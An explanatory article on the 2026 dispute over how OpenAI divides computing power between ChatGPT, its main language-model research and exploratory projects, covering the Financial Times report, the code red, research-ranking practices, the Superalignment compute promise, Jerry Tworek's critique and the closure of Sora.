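# The dispute over how OpenAI divides computing power between ChatGPT and exploratory research, 2026

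## What the Financial Times reported, and what led up to it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has a limited supply of computing power. It must divide that supply between answering ChatGPT's users, improving the models behind ChatGPT, and testing ideas that may take years to produce results or may never do so. Since February 2026, the company's research leadership and a group of current and former employees have given conflicting accounts of how OpenAI divides its computing power and whether its more speculative research gets too little.

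The disagreement became public on 3 February 2026, when Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources away from experimental work and towards the large language models (LLMs) that power ChatGPT. LLMs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Criddle attributed the claim to ten unnamed current and former employees, and linked the change to competition from Google and the AI company Anthropic and to the exit of senior staff. The Irish Times published the same text as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account, saying that long-term, foundational research still used most of the company's computing power.

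The article's central claim has the broadest support. Criddle attributes much of the detail to fewer people, or doesn't specify how many.

| Claim | Stated source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to LLMs | Ten current and former employees |
| Researchers outside LLMs often got too little compute, or none | "Multiple people close to the company" |
| The teams behind Sora (video) and DALL-E (images) felt short of resources | "People familiar with the matter" |
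| OpenAI wound down other projects unrelated to language models | One person |
| Leaders turned down the researcher Jerry Tworek's appeals for compute and staff | "People close to Tworek" |
| Long-term research still takes most of the compute | Mark Chen, on the record |

A reader cannot tell how much these groups overlap, how many of the ten still worked at OpenAI, or which teams they came from. The company had about 3,200 employees at the time, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*. Apart from Chen, every insider Criddle quoted directly and identified as current or former staff had already left. Former researchers can give good evidence about their own refused requests, but probably weaker evidence about the company-wide total, which few people below the top executives would have reason to see.

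The article also gives no figures for compute, such as the number of chips, the budget, or the share used for experimental work before or after the change. Its main claim is about "resources", which covers staff as well as chips. The ten employees' accounts therefore indicate the direction of the change and roughly when it happened, but not its size.

### Compute, and why one stock of chips has rival uses

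In AI, "compute" means computing power. In this dispute it mostly refers to time on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Engineers measure it in chip-hours, dollars or arithmetic operations.

Training a model begins with pre-training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. This process is repeated over a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes the model's answers, for example to make them helpful and friendly. Part of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a score for each one guides the adjustments.

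Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The model's internal numbers now stay fixed, but the chips do the same kind of multiplication as in training, so a GPU that answers users in the afternoon can run an experiment at night. A company with 1,000 GPUs would have 24,000 chip-hours a day. If its users took up 15,000 of them, 9,000 would remain for everything else. Moving chips between uses is harder in practice, because a large training run needs many chips wired closely together for weeks, while inference can run on smaller groups and has to follow changes in demand through the day. Over a few months, though, managers can move a good deal of capacity from one to the other.

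Kahn and colleagues recalled that ChatGPT was already growing so fast at the end of 2024 that OpenAI complained of struggling to find enough computing power for it. According to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), the company had long underestimated both how many people would use ChatGPT and how much training and usage would cost.

R&D compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. It covers experiments, generating synthetic data (training material that other models generate), training runs and evaluation. The final training run, which produces the model the company releases, is only a small part of it.

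R&D compute can be divided further between OpenAI's main line and exploratory research. The main line is the work that scales and improves OpenAI's current language models through pre-training, reinforcement learning and post-training. Exploratory research is work on ideas whose payoff is uncertain or distant. The two overlap, since a researcher can run a highly speculative experiment on an ordinary LLM, and much of the disagreement depends on how different people classify such experiments.

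In these terms, the ten employees described compute moving within research and development, from exploratory research outside the main line to the main line itself. This differs from the complaint that ChatGPT's users have taken the researchers' chips. The ten could be right even if OpenAI increased its R&D compute every year and spent more on it than on inference.

### From a research preview to a code red

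OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, an early version meant partly for learning how people would use it. It became one of the fastest-growing products in the industry, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded with an internal "code red". Three years later, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that the two companies' positions had reversed. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 and added it to many of its products, including Search, the same day. Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on several independent benchmarks.

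By then, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but the company made no profit and had promised more than $1 trillion to its suppliers of chips and cloud computing, the Associated Press reported in Newsday.

On Monday 1 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red in a memo to staff. At OpenAI the term means an order to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on a single goal, in this case improving ChatGPT, with speed, reliability and personalisation first. Altman called for a "surge", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The memo set up a daily call for the people responsible for the chatbot and encouraged temporary transfers between teams, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*, which relayed a report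 from The Verge.

To make room, Altman delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant named Pulse. These are all products, and according to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI's financial plans relied on advertising and shopping as major sources of revenue. The Wall Street Journal also reported an eight-week pause for the video generator Sora, which is closer to research. The memo is therefore good evidence that Altman could redirect people and money to ChatGPT at short notice, but much weaker evidence that exploratory research lost compute, because little of what he is known to have postponed was exploratory research.

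OpenAI had declared code reds before this one, Chen told Bloomberg in an interview that Metz wrote up later that month in *Not the first time OpenAI declared ‘Code Red’, top executive reveals*. Chen said, "We do this when we want to have this focusing effort", and that the current one covered chat, reasoning and the core ChatGPT product. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, reports that Altman mentioned an earlier code red in 2025, over the Chinese company DeepSeek, and expected to call one or two a year "for a long time".

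This one was to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second large product release. Criddle's article came out about a week after that planned end, and her sources dated the refused requests for compute to "recent months". The refusals could be a side effect of the emergency if most of them fell within the eight weeks, but they look more like a policy if they began earlier. The claim that OpenAI closed projects unrelated to language models covers the whole past year, but it comes from one person.

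### An older division inside the company

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest contemporary account of the choice behind the code red. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) wrote that Altman was "taking sides" in a long-standing split between popularity with everyday consumers and a "quest for research greatness". OpenAI's founding aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can outthink people at almost any task. The reporters took Altman to be suggesting that OpenAI might have to pause that pursuit to survive.

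*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reposts a longer text of the Journal article, describes two camps. Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, pressed for more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers prioritized the most advanced technology, even where it did little for the ordinary chatbot. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict between the two, saying the company intends to spread the benefits of AGI through wide adoption.

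Jakub Pachocki was on the research side of this division. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Pachocki had been research director until May 2024, when he succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. He pushed hard for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, o1, appeared in preview in September 2024. Reasoning models did well on difficult questions but needed far more compute, and were too slow to be much help with tasks like drafting an email.

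ChatGPT's popularity came more from a different model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. People who worked on early versions told the Journal that this training did little to improve results on internal tests of science or reasoning. Yet those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. In the code red memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" of this sort and named LM Arena as a place where OpenAI should lead.

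So there was a gap between what appealed to consumers and what researchers wanted to pursue, and OpenAI could measure it. But the Journal's "research" is largely work on reasoning models, which are LLMs and therefore belong to the main line as defined above. The two articles did not document the same cut. The Journal described a contest between two ways of improving language models. Criddle's article in the Financial Times described what happened to people who wanted to work on something else, and its sources were complaining about how that work was treated.

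### Three departures

Jerry Tworek's career crosses both divisions. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview from shortly after he left. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he worked on GPT-4, belonged to the core group behind o1 and its successor o3, and most recently ran the team for reasoning models.

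On 5 January 2026, five weeks into the code red, Tworek announced that he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". His public statement is firmer evidence than most of the other evidence, but it does not mention compute. The link to compute comes from unnamed people, who told Criddle that Tworek had quarrelled with Pachocki over resources for continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data after training without losing what it had already learned.

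Criddle's article also lists Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham among those who left "over the strategic shift", but further down it gives different reasons for their exits, neither of which is about compute.

Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, more than two months before the code red. In a farewell message he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on reporting by Wired. The research in question was on AI's effects on the economy, and his complaint was about independence and the freedom to publish. Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world, in a message quoted in Landymore's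 *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. An economics team needs very little compute compared with model training, so its troubles are almost no evidence of how OpenAI divides its chips.

Vallone's case bears more directly on ChatGPT's priorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that she founded OpenAI's model policy team and spent her last year there working on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. She moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told Criddle that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. The Journal reporters had linked part of that problem to the training on user preferences that made GPT-4o so popular, so her departure may well be part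 of the story of what OpenAI was willing to do for ChatGPT's growth. But neither of Criddle's sources said she had asked for compute and failed to get it.

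## How OpenAI decides which projects get compute

OpenAI first splits its chips between serving users and research, and its research leaders then divide the research share among projects. A researcher can end up short of chips because a popular new feature draws them away from the whole research division, or because the leaders give them to another project. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times complained mostly about how the leaders divide chips among projects.

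"Research" also means something different in each of the two decisions. In the first, it covers all R&D compute, including the training of ChatGPT's next model. The second determines how much of that compute goes to exploratory research, and how much of the exploratory research is outside the main line.

### Splitting the chips between users and research

OpenAI cannot quickly increase its total computing power. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, said in a spring 2026 podcast interview that the company has to commit to buying compute 18 months before delivery, and sometimes 24 months or more, according to the transcript on the website Versolexis. If demand jumps suddenly, OpenAI mostly has to limit its service or take chips from some other use. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* is based on the same interview.

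OpenAI added an image generator to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025. Users flooded the tool with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and it brought in a million new users in under an hour. In response, OpenAI temporarily capped usage, slowed the release of other features and borrowed computing power from its research division, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. In May, Altman said the surge had forced the company to "do a lot of unnatural things", as Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect* reported.

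OpenAI's chief executive has confirmed that a product launch can take chips from research. Both accounts use the word "borrow", which suggests that research got them back. In his remark, Altman didn't say how many chips moved, for how long, or whose experiments had to wait. Exploratory research may have lost nothing if OpenAI paused a large training run for a future ChatGPT model, but it may have lost a good deal if the company collected small groups of chips from many researchers. The second possibility seems at least as plausible, since a large training run is hard to interrupt.

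OpenAI's research and product teams were already competing for chips in 2023. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described the competition in an email to colleagues on 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The email was released in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) gives its date and recipients. Scott called the tension between the two sides natural. He wrote that the products' success had drawn staff and GPUs to ChatGPT and to the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. His account is informed but second-hand, since he was giving Microsoft's "best understanding" of a partner's internal affairs.

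Public statements don't make clear who makes the final decision on the split. In August 2026, Hayden Field described a large shift of authority to Brockman in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Fidji Simo, who had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT the year before, had left. Brockman now ran all consumer and business products and the infrastructure build-out, while Altman focused on the longer term. Field said that allocating compute had caused problems for every OpenAI executive, with researchers sometimes complaining that they had too little and the product side wanting all of it.

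Brockman therefore manages the products that compete with research for chips. But he has also worked closely with the people who train the models. In the spring interview, he said he had spent most of the previous 18 months on GPU infrastructure and supporting the training teams. So his new role is only weak evidence that products will get chips ahead of research more often.

His public comments show how tight the supply of compute is. In the spring he said OpenAI's two top-ranked applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its user, and that the company would not have enough compute even for those two. He also said the pain of allocating compute "goes up, not down, over time".

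OpenAI can free chips by canceling projects. It was then closing its video generator, Sora, and Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to focus. A cancellation like this affects both decisions, because it frees the chips that served the product's users and removes a reason to fund the research behind it. Some of the Sora research continued, redirected to robotics. Image generation in ChatGPT kept its priority because, Brockman explained, it is based on the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT language models, while Sora's models are built in a very different way. Sharing technology with the GPT models evidently helps a project keep its compute.

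Peter Hoeschele, who runs the team behind OpenAI's Stargate data centres, has questioned whether the split between training models and running them is a useful way to think about the chips. When Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk asked him how OpenAI divides compute between the two, Hoeschele replied, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference" (Muppidi, *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*). He said the models were now essentially in constant training, whereas OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point.

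Reinforcement learning is one reason research and inference are hard to separate, because the model generates many answers while it trains. This work counts as inference if OpenAI's chips are classified by type of computation, but as research if they are classified by purpose.

### Ranking 300 projects

Mark Chen described the second decision in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). The podcast came out on 1 December 2025, the day of Altman's code red memo. Chen had recorded it earlier, a few days after Google released Gemini 3, so he was describing OpenAI's normal procedure before the emergency.

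Every one to two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review all the company's research projects in a spreadsheet of about 300 entries. They try to understand each project as well as they can, then rank them. Chen said a research organisation of about 500 people needs to know its core priorities. He and Pachocki tell researchers these priorities directly and also signal them through how they allocate compute.

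These figures imply an average of fewer than two researchers per project. Large training runs must occupy many more than two, so many of the other projects probably take up all or part of one person's work. Even at ten minutes per project, the two executives would need 50 hours to rank the whole list once, so for the lower part they presumably rely a good deal on what research managers tell them.

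Chen said it was important to keep the "core roadmap" in view during the exercise. Other work could exist, but it had to be "clearly number two". He said the hardest decisions were about projects "we just can't fund right now". He also agreed with his interviewer that people do all they can to get GPUs from him, and said they were very creative in trying to make "backroom deals".

Employees described what appears to be the same process from the applicants' side. The Irish Times reported that researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology before they can start a project. Other large technology companies have similar arrangements. The refusals employees described were responses to these applications, and some researchers who did get credits received too few to validate their work. It is unclear how the applications feed into the spreadsheet. One person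 familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said that life outside the central teams was becoming "increasingly political", which fits Chen's remark about backroom deals.

The two sides disagree less about the procedure than their public argument makes it seem. Two months before the Financial Times article, Chen said that some projects go without funding and that researchers lobby for chips. The employees added that the refusals fell heavily on work outside language models. Chen and Pachocki could produce that pattern without any rule against such work. If the core roadmap consists of plans for better language models, a project on something else will tend to rank low however good it is.

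### When a grant is too small to produce a result

The complaint about small grants may matter as much as the one about outright refusals. An experiment usually needs a minimum amount of compute to show whether an idea works, so a researcher who gets half that amount usually won't get even a partial answer.

The imaginary company with 1,000 GPUs from earlier has 9,000 chip-hours a day left for research after serving its users, or 270,000 over a 30-day month. Its leaders rank ten projects and give more chip-hours to those nearer the top. For simplicity, this example assumes that every project needs at least 10,000 chip-hours to produce a result, though real experiments vary enormously in how much compute they need.

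| Rank (invented) | Chip-hours granted | Enough for a result? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 60,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 30,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 20,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 15,000 | Yes |
| 6 | 10,000 | Just |
| 7 | 6,000 | No |
| 8 | 4,000 | No |
| 9 | 3,000 | No |
| 10 | 2,000 | No |

All ten projects are on the list and have some compute, but the bottom four cannot finish their experiments. Those four use a combined 15,000 chip-hours, under 6% of the total. That would have been enough for one complete experiment and half of another.

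If researchers can carry over unused credits, project 7 gets its result in the second month and project 10 in the fifth. Neither project ever gets a result if unused credits expire whenever the leaders draw up a new ranking.

Chen's reply to the Financial Times mentioned "hundreds of bottom-up projects", meaning projects that researchers proposed. The number shows that OpenAI lets many people pursue their own ideas, but judging their chances also requires knowing how many projects get enough compute to test those ideas. In the invented company, a spokesperson could truthfully announce ten active projects even though four of the teams had too little compute to test anything.

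Small grants are also hard to justify from the leaders' point of view. They could have refused the bottom four projects and given the chips to project 1, or picked one of the four and given it enough chips. Dividing the remaining chips among all four avoids some unpleasant conversations, but in the example it produces no results.

### Fewer bets, and some slack for managers

By June 2026 Chen was describing a somewhat different system. In an interview with Latent Space, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he said OpenAI was focusing its bets and trying "a little bit more directive compute allocation". The leaders give large blocks of compute to a few big bets, say three to five from each research organisation within the company, and tie those bets into the main roadmap.

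Managers also receive flexible pools of compute, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the allocations that Chen and Pachocki set. Chen said he did not like to micromanage them. He thinks the overall roadmap should stay stable, but that each round of compute allocation is a chance to ask whether chips and people are working on the right things.

Chen named three top-level organisations: one for pre-training, one for reinforcement learning, and one for alignment and post-training (alignment here means making models behave as people intend). All three work on stages of making a language model. Chen said that each looks for ways to scale the main line and for new bets that could change how the models scale. If only these three put forward bets, the company has between nine and fifteen of them, far fewer than 300 projects.

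Exploratory research can therefore do well under this system if it concerns language models. A researcher with a radical idea about reinforcement learning has an obvious organisation to take it to, and the idea could become one of its bets. Someone who wants to work on a different kind of AI system would probably have to persuade a manager to give it compute from a flexible pool.

The pools could still help that person. In the invented example, a manager with the last 15,000 chip-hours could fund project 10 in full despite its rank. But the manager could also top up project 1, since Chen explicitly allows managers to use the pools to change the prescribed amounts. How much room this leaves for unfashionable ideas depends on the size of the pools and on what OpenAI rewards its managers for.

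Chen also described how such ideas can reach the roadmap. He said OpenAI's leaders like to be shown that they are wrong, that a researcher can come to them with "cold hard evidence", and that many core parts of the roadmap began with someone whose idea no manager was promoting. His account counters the charge that everything comes from the top, but researchers in this field usually get evidence by running experiments, so they need compute before they have anything to show. Employees' complaint that grants are too small to validate research concerns this first step. A modest amount of compute matters more at this stage than later, when a successful project already has its leaders' support.

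### The promise of 20% for Superalignment

OpenAI once tried to protect long-term exploratory research by publicly promising it a share of compute. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, created to work out how people could control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. The company promised them a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be delivered over four years.

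*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

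A hypothetical example shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then doubled its use every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Under the 5% reading, the team would get 20 units, or 1.3%. Under the most generous of these readings, it would get 20 units every year, for a total of 80, or 5.3%. A listener who took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 300.

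The team instead got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI's leaders reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, any researcher could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU time for a new project. Kahn's sources said the leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among others who took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

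The refusals are stronger evidence than the missed percentage. If the promise is read as putting most of the compute in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team very little by 2024 and still kept its word. But the sources say OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Leike supported the gist of this under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

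Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. The team no longer had anyone with enough standing to argue for its allocation. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, a project's compute depended partly on who argued for it. The later remarks about politics and backroom deals suggest the same.

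OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month, ten months into the four years, and moved its members to other work. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and set out a different approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing.

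## The critics' case: work outside the main language models is starved

The critics' case is mostly about exploratory research outside the main language models, such as work on video, images or new ways for machines to learn. Researchers who wanted to do this work had no public promise of compute like the one made to the Superalignment team.

### "A second-class citizen to the main bets"

One person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said the company now treats language models as "an engineering problem", according to an article carried by The Irish Times. In other words, its staff roughly know what to do and mostly need to do it on a larger scale. The person granted that OpenAI gets "really big gains" from more compute, more data and better algorithms, but said "original blue-sky research" had become "quite tough".

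Because work on the main language models succeeds so reliably, OpenAI's leaders always have an obvious use for the next spare chip, and a researcher with an untested idea has to compete with that use. If that work were failing, the leaders would have to look for alternatives.

A former senior employee said the company was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that getting resources for it was "made really difficult". People who tried felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Chen, speaking as a manager, had said much the same when he called work outside the core roadmap "clearly number two".

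Some of the former employees were fairly sympathetic to the leadership. One described a "crazy, cut-throat race" in which companies spend enormous sums and so stick to what they know best. Another said Google and Anthropic had stronger models, which made slowing down riskier for OpenAI. On this view, the leaders are responding sensibly to pressure, even though exploratory research suffers.

### Tworek on how laboratories become cautious

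Among the critics who have spoken under their own names, Jerry Tworek has made the argument most fully. In a Core Memory interview released on 22 January 2026, he said high-risk work had become hard to do at OpenAI as the company grew more conservative. He thinks the same has happened at the other large AI companies.

Tworek attributes this partly to competition. Companies must keep showing strength to keep their users and justify their GPU spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of the same interview, describes a race to have the best model every quarter. In such a race, a two-year project can contribute nothing to the next seven releases.

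Tworek also blamed OpenAI's organisational structure. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so research that crosses their boundaries is hard to arrange. When OpenAI had 30 people, he could move between research directions. One example is continual learning, which he wanted to pursue. A model that keeps learning while people use it would blur the line between training and inference, and it might need changes from several teams that each have other work to finish.

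Tworek thinks pay adds to the caution. He called salaries in AI "pretty crazy these days" and said that researchers with so much to lose choose short-term wins over risky bets. High pay could also have the opposite effect if researchers already have enough of the money to afford losing their jobs. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, which could make them a little bolder.

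Tworek's broadest complaint is that the laboratories are all improving the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, and that most users cannot tell the best models apart. If the big laboratories were pursuing different ideas, a researcher OpenAI turned down could take the project to another one, and the field would lose little. But Tworek said that people outside the mainstream struggle to find a place anywhere. He did name exceptions, including Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, and the researcher Yann LeCun.

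A week later he gave a second interview, which Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarises. He compared the laboratories to the makers of commercial aircraft, whose planes look the same because economics pushes every manufacturer towards the same design. Any laboratory that spends heavily on something different risks losing customers to those that don't, so each has a reason to leave exploration to the others, even though all of them might gain from more of it.

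Some of what he said in that interview supports OpenAI's leaders. He attributed nearly all competitive success in AI to focus, and said companies are very bad at doing several hard things at once. He said OpenAI lost ground in coding because it had concentrated on its consumer product. He also praised its decision to push ahead with reasoning models when the first one, o1, had little practical use. OpenAI's leaders backed that risky bet, although it was still a bet on language models.

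The two interviews suggest that Tworek doesn't think another chief scientist would have acted very differently from Pachocki. He thinks a large laboratory in a close race is a bad place for this kind of research. He has since founded a company, Core Automation, to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that big laboratories neglect such ideas, though he made the argument before he founded the company and gave up a senior job to act on it.

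### Exploration and exploitation

The organisation theorist James March set out the general form of this argument in a 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March used "exploitation" to mean refining what an organisation already does well, and "exploration" to mean trying new alternatives. The returns to exploitation tend to be quick and fairly predictable, while the returns to exploration are uncertain, distant and often negative.

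An organisation that learns from its results will therefore see exploitation succeed first and do more of it. As it gets better at its existing methods, untried ones look worse by comparison. March argued that this process can improve performance in the short run and destroy the organisation in the long run.

An invented example shows what this does to a ranking of projects. Two proposals each need 10,000 chip-hours.

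| | Improve a known method | Test a new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 5% |
| Value if it succeeds | 10 | 600 |
| When the value arrives | Within three months | After three years |
| Expected value within three months | 9 | 0 |
| Expected value in the long run | 9 | 30 |

Leaders who rank by results expected in the next quarter will put the new approach last, even though its expected value is more than three times as high. The delay doesn't justify this ranking, because even discounted by 20% a year for three years (dividing by 1.2 three times), the new approach is still worth about 17. Leaders with a short horizon can make this mistake even if they have no prejudice against new ideas.

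The mistake also tends to recur, because each time the known method is chosen, staff learn more about it, while the 5% remains a guess. Chen has said researchers can change the leaders' minds with "cold hard evidence", but after ten such choices they have evidence only for the known method.

But the example's conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. With the same discount for delay, the new approach beats the known method only if that chance is above about 2.6%. The leaders would be right to refuse it at 2% but badly wrong to do so at 5%. Nobody can measure such a difference before doing the research, so two honest experts could easily disagree by that much. A difference that small may explain a dispute like the one between Tworek and Pachocki.

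### Does a race make caution sensible?

Tworek treats the race for the best model as a reason for caution. March's paper complicates this, because it also covers organisations that care mainly about beating their rivals. An average performance almost never beats many rivals, so an organisation that wants to come first should accept more risk.

Suppose five laboratories each release a model whose quality is drawn at random from the same bell curve. Each laboratory has a 20% chance of having the best model. If one takes more risks and doubles the spread of its results without improving its average, its chances of coming first and of coming last both rise to about 31%.

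The race therefore discourages exploration only if a laboratory fears coming last more than it values coming first. Tworek said customers can switch whenever they want, which would make a bad quarter expensive. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher and now a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, told Criddle that OpenAI's advantage had "shifted from research to user behaviour" and that users are hard to dislodge. She was explaining why investors needn't worry about who has the best model, but if she is right, OpenAI could survive a few weak releases and has more room to explore than talk of a cut-throat race implies.

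### What has to be true of OpenAI

March's argument is about organisations in general, so it explains OpenAI's refusals only if the company's leaders favour near-term results when they rank projects. Their frequent reviews and the priority they give the core roadmap suggest that they do, but leaders who meet every two months can still consider what will matter in five years. The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark from people familiar with the Sora and DALL-E teams, who said the company considered those projects less relevant to ChatGPT, a judgement about a product's needs.

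The critics must also show that the refused projects would be a better use of the chips than whatever received them. They only have to show this for the last few chips, which is easier than showing that exploratory research deserves more compute than the main line. In the invented company from the previous section, the top project received 120,000 chip-hours. Moving 10,000 of them would take away a twelfth of that project's compute and be enough for one complete experiment elsewhere. If the extra compute was bringing the top project only small improvements, the transfer would be worth making even for an experiment that was unlikely to succeed. It would be a poor trade if the top project were a training run that needed all its chips at once.

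A third condition concerns where OpenAI explores. March's distinction depends on how uncertain the work is, not on the type of model. If OpenAI does a great deal of exploratory research on language models, as it did with reasoning, the critics can't fairly say that it has stopped exploring. They can say it explores only around one design, which is closer to Tworek's objection. That would hurt OpenAI badly only if the design has limits that its staff can't overcome.

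Lastly, the critics' case requires that OpenAI lose something by leaving discoveries to others, since it could let rivals pay for the failures and then copy whatever works. Tworek argued in the second interview that ideas spread but an early lead compounds, as OpenAI's did in both pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning. He also thinks OpenAI later let Google catch up through its own mistakes, so such a lead evidently has to be maintained.

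### Sora and DALL-E

The best-documented cut is Sora. OpenAI presented the first version in February 2024 and released Sora 2, with an app for making and sharing videos, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI described Sora as research as well as a product. Its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says that the team was working on "world simulation" and that such systems would be critical for training AI that understands the physical world.

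OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026 in a four-sentence post, according to Fortune's *AI plot twist* (2026). The company had recently told employees to stop spending time on "side quests". The app closed on 26 April. The announcement came seven weeks after Criddle reported that the Sora team felt neglected, so her unnamed sources were right that video had become a low priority for the company.

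Brockman has given two reasons for the decision. In the spring he told Big Technology that Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and that OpenAI could not sustain both with limited compute. When the interviewer asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes", but defended the need to choose. In September he told Stratechery that OpenAI could not prioritize the entertainment side of the consumer business.

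The spring explanation supports the critics much better than the September one, because it is about which kind of research to pursue rather than which market to serve. When OpenAI announced the closure, it tied the decision to a discussion of broader research priorities, according to eWeek's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown*.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to close Sora. The app cost about $1 million a day, and its users fell from roughly a million to half a million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also had copyright problems and worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. Most companies would close a product in that condition, whatever they thought of the research behind it.

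Most of the $1 million a day presumably paid for inference, the computing needed to generate users' videos. If all of it went on chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have paid for about 20,000 GPUs running around the clock. Brockman has said OpenAI trained its Astra model on more than 100,000. By this rough estimate, Sora used a sizeable amount of compute, but closing the app took those chips from people making videos, not from researchers.

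The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models, which fits the critics' description much better than the closure of the app does. The Sora team had proposed training a new model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's processing capacity to a model code-named Spud before it announced the shutdown. Brockman described Spud as a new pre-trained base for the GPT series, the product of perhaps two years of research. In this case, OpenAI stopped work outside its main language models and gave them the chips. The account does not specify how many of those chips had served Sora's users and how many had trained its models.

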